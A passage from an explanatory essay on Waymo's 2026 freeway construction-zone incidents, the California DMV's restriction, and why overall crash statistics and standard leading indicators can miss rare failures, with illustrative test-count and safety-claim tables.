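Suspension might have been the right response even if the regulator had had the powers of 2026. To impose a narrower restriction, a regulator must know which part of the claim has failed, and it depends heavily on the company's data to find out. If it cannot trust the company's account of one crash, it has little basis for deciding that the cars are still safe at lower speeds or in another district.

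### Waymo on the freeway

The DMV had a clearer case for a partial restriction three years later. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had begun using freeways in five areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the company's count of its operating areas as 13, while other reports say 15.

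The trouble with roadworks began well before November. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and restrictions and corrective actions followed, as the DMV told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from entering construction zones on highways, according to a TechCrunch report to which KQED links. (A recall of this kind need not bring cars back to a garage, as the remedy is often new software.)

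In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the bar covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the bar became public six days later.

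California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that rides on city streets continued and that the company planned to keep testing with trained specialists.

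The DMV imposed the restriction because the cars repeatedly entered zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, even after the earlier restrictions and fixes. It called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that it has complied and is evaluating its performance, and that no collision or injury resulted. Both accounts can be accurate, since a hazard can exist without causing a collision or injury. The restriction has no end date and stays in place until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

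Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

The nationwide pause is consistent with a bounded claim, because if the same software drives in Phoenix and Burlingame, evidence against it in one place is a reason to doubt it in the other, whichever regulator has authority there. Keeping the city service open is also defensible, because a freeway claim and a street claim can rest on different evidence and involve very different speeds. But city streets have roadworks too, so if the cars failed on the freeway because they misread cones and signs, Waymo should check every part of the street claim that relies on reading them correctly.

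### How a good record can hide a bad condition

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends partly on how it chose the comparable drivers, but the mileage is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

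The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because even 270 million miles without a death would only roughly match the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case.

Nor can the total show how the cars behave in one uncommon condition. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet has 18. With an invented split, the crashes could be divided like this:

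| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All other driving | 99.9 | 17 |
| At freeway construction closures | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

This fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many at closures. If its engineers eliminated every crash at closures, the overall reduction would rise only from 82% to 83%, so a company that tracked only that figure would hardly notice the problem or its solution. The people at risk also differ, since a road worker in a closed lane gains little from the fleet's good record at city junctions.

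A count of injury crashes also leaves out the November incidents if, as Waymo reports, nobody was hurt. The DMV acted on the number of times cars entered a place where they could have hit someone, which is closer to a leading indicator, while the crash rate is a lagging one.

Even standard leading indicators might have missed these events. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. But a car that enters an empty closed lane may have nothing ahead of it for hundreds of metres, so both measures could show no danger until it reaches the workers. The fleet would need an indicator that measures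 whether its cars stay out of closures.

### What remains inference

Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, and after the company took corrective action, cars entered a closure again in November. The fix therefore did not prevent every such entry, but the public facts don't show that it was useless. It might have worked for the kinds of closure seen in May and failed on a different layout of cones, or the cars might have entered the November closure for an unrelated reason.

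Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's gives how often the cars meet closures and handle them correctly. Three entries in 30 closures would be a much worse record than three in 10,000. The three cars at Burlingame probably ran the same software and met the same cones, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to three independent ones.

It is even harder to infer how Waymo's engineers had assessed the risk. They may have believed the tests of the June fix were sufficient, or known of a remaining weakness and judged it tolerable. The cars may have been inside their ODD when they approached the closure, or may have failed to notice they were leaving it. Outsiders cannot settle these questions from the incidents, but a regulator can by asking for the safety case and its test records.

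The data from 270 million miles of driving cannot settle them either, because they end in June, around the time of the recall, and almost certainly combine many versions of the software. They are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing cars has produced a safe service overall, but showing that the next version will stay out of construction closures requires testing that version at closures.

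The number of tests needed depends on the limit. By the rule of three, 300 different closures without an entry would show that the cars enter at most 1% of them. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a day could still enter one a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 closures without an entry. Specialists behind the wheel could collect some of these on real freeways. Engineers could also stage unusual layouts on a track and in simulation, but they would not count those difficult cases towards the rate.

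With invented figures, a claim for reopening the freeways could read:

| Statement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Supported work | Driverless passenger trips on freeways, with the vehicle model and software version on record. |
| Tasks and conditions | Named freeways. Routes avoid known closures, but the car must also respond safely to unannounced closures and police traffic breaks. |
| Criteria met | At most 0.1% of closures entered, at 95% confidence, in addition to the limit on injury crashes. |
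| Evidence and assumptions | 3,000 varied closures with a specialist at the wheel and no entry; track tests of unusual layouts. Assumes that cones, signs and patrol vehicles resemble those in the tests. |
| Restriction or revalidation | Any entry into a closure suspends driverless freeway trips with that software in every state, until engineers find the cause and test the correction. |
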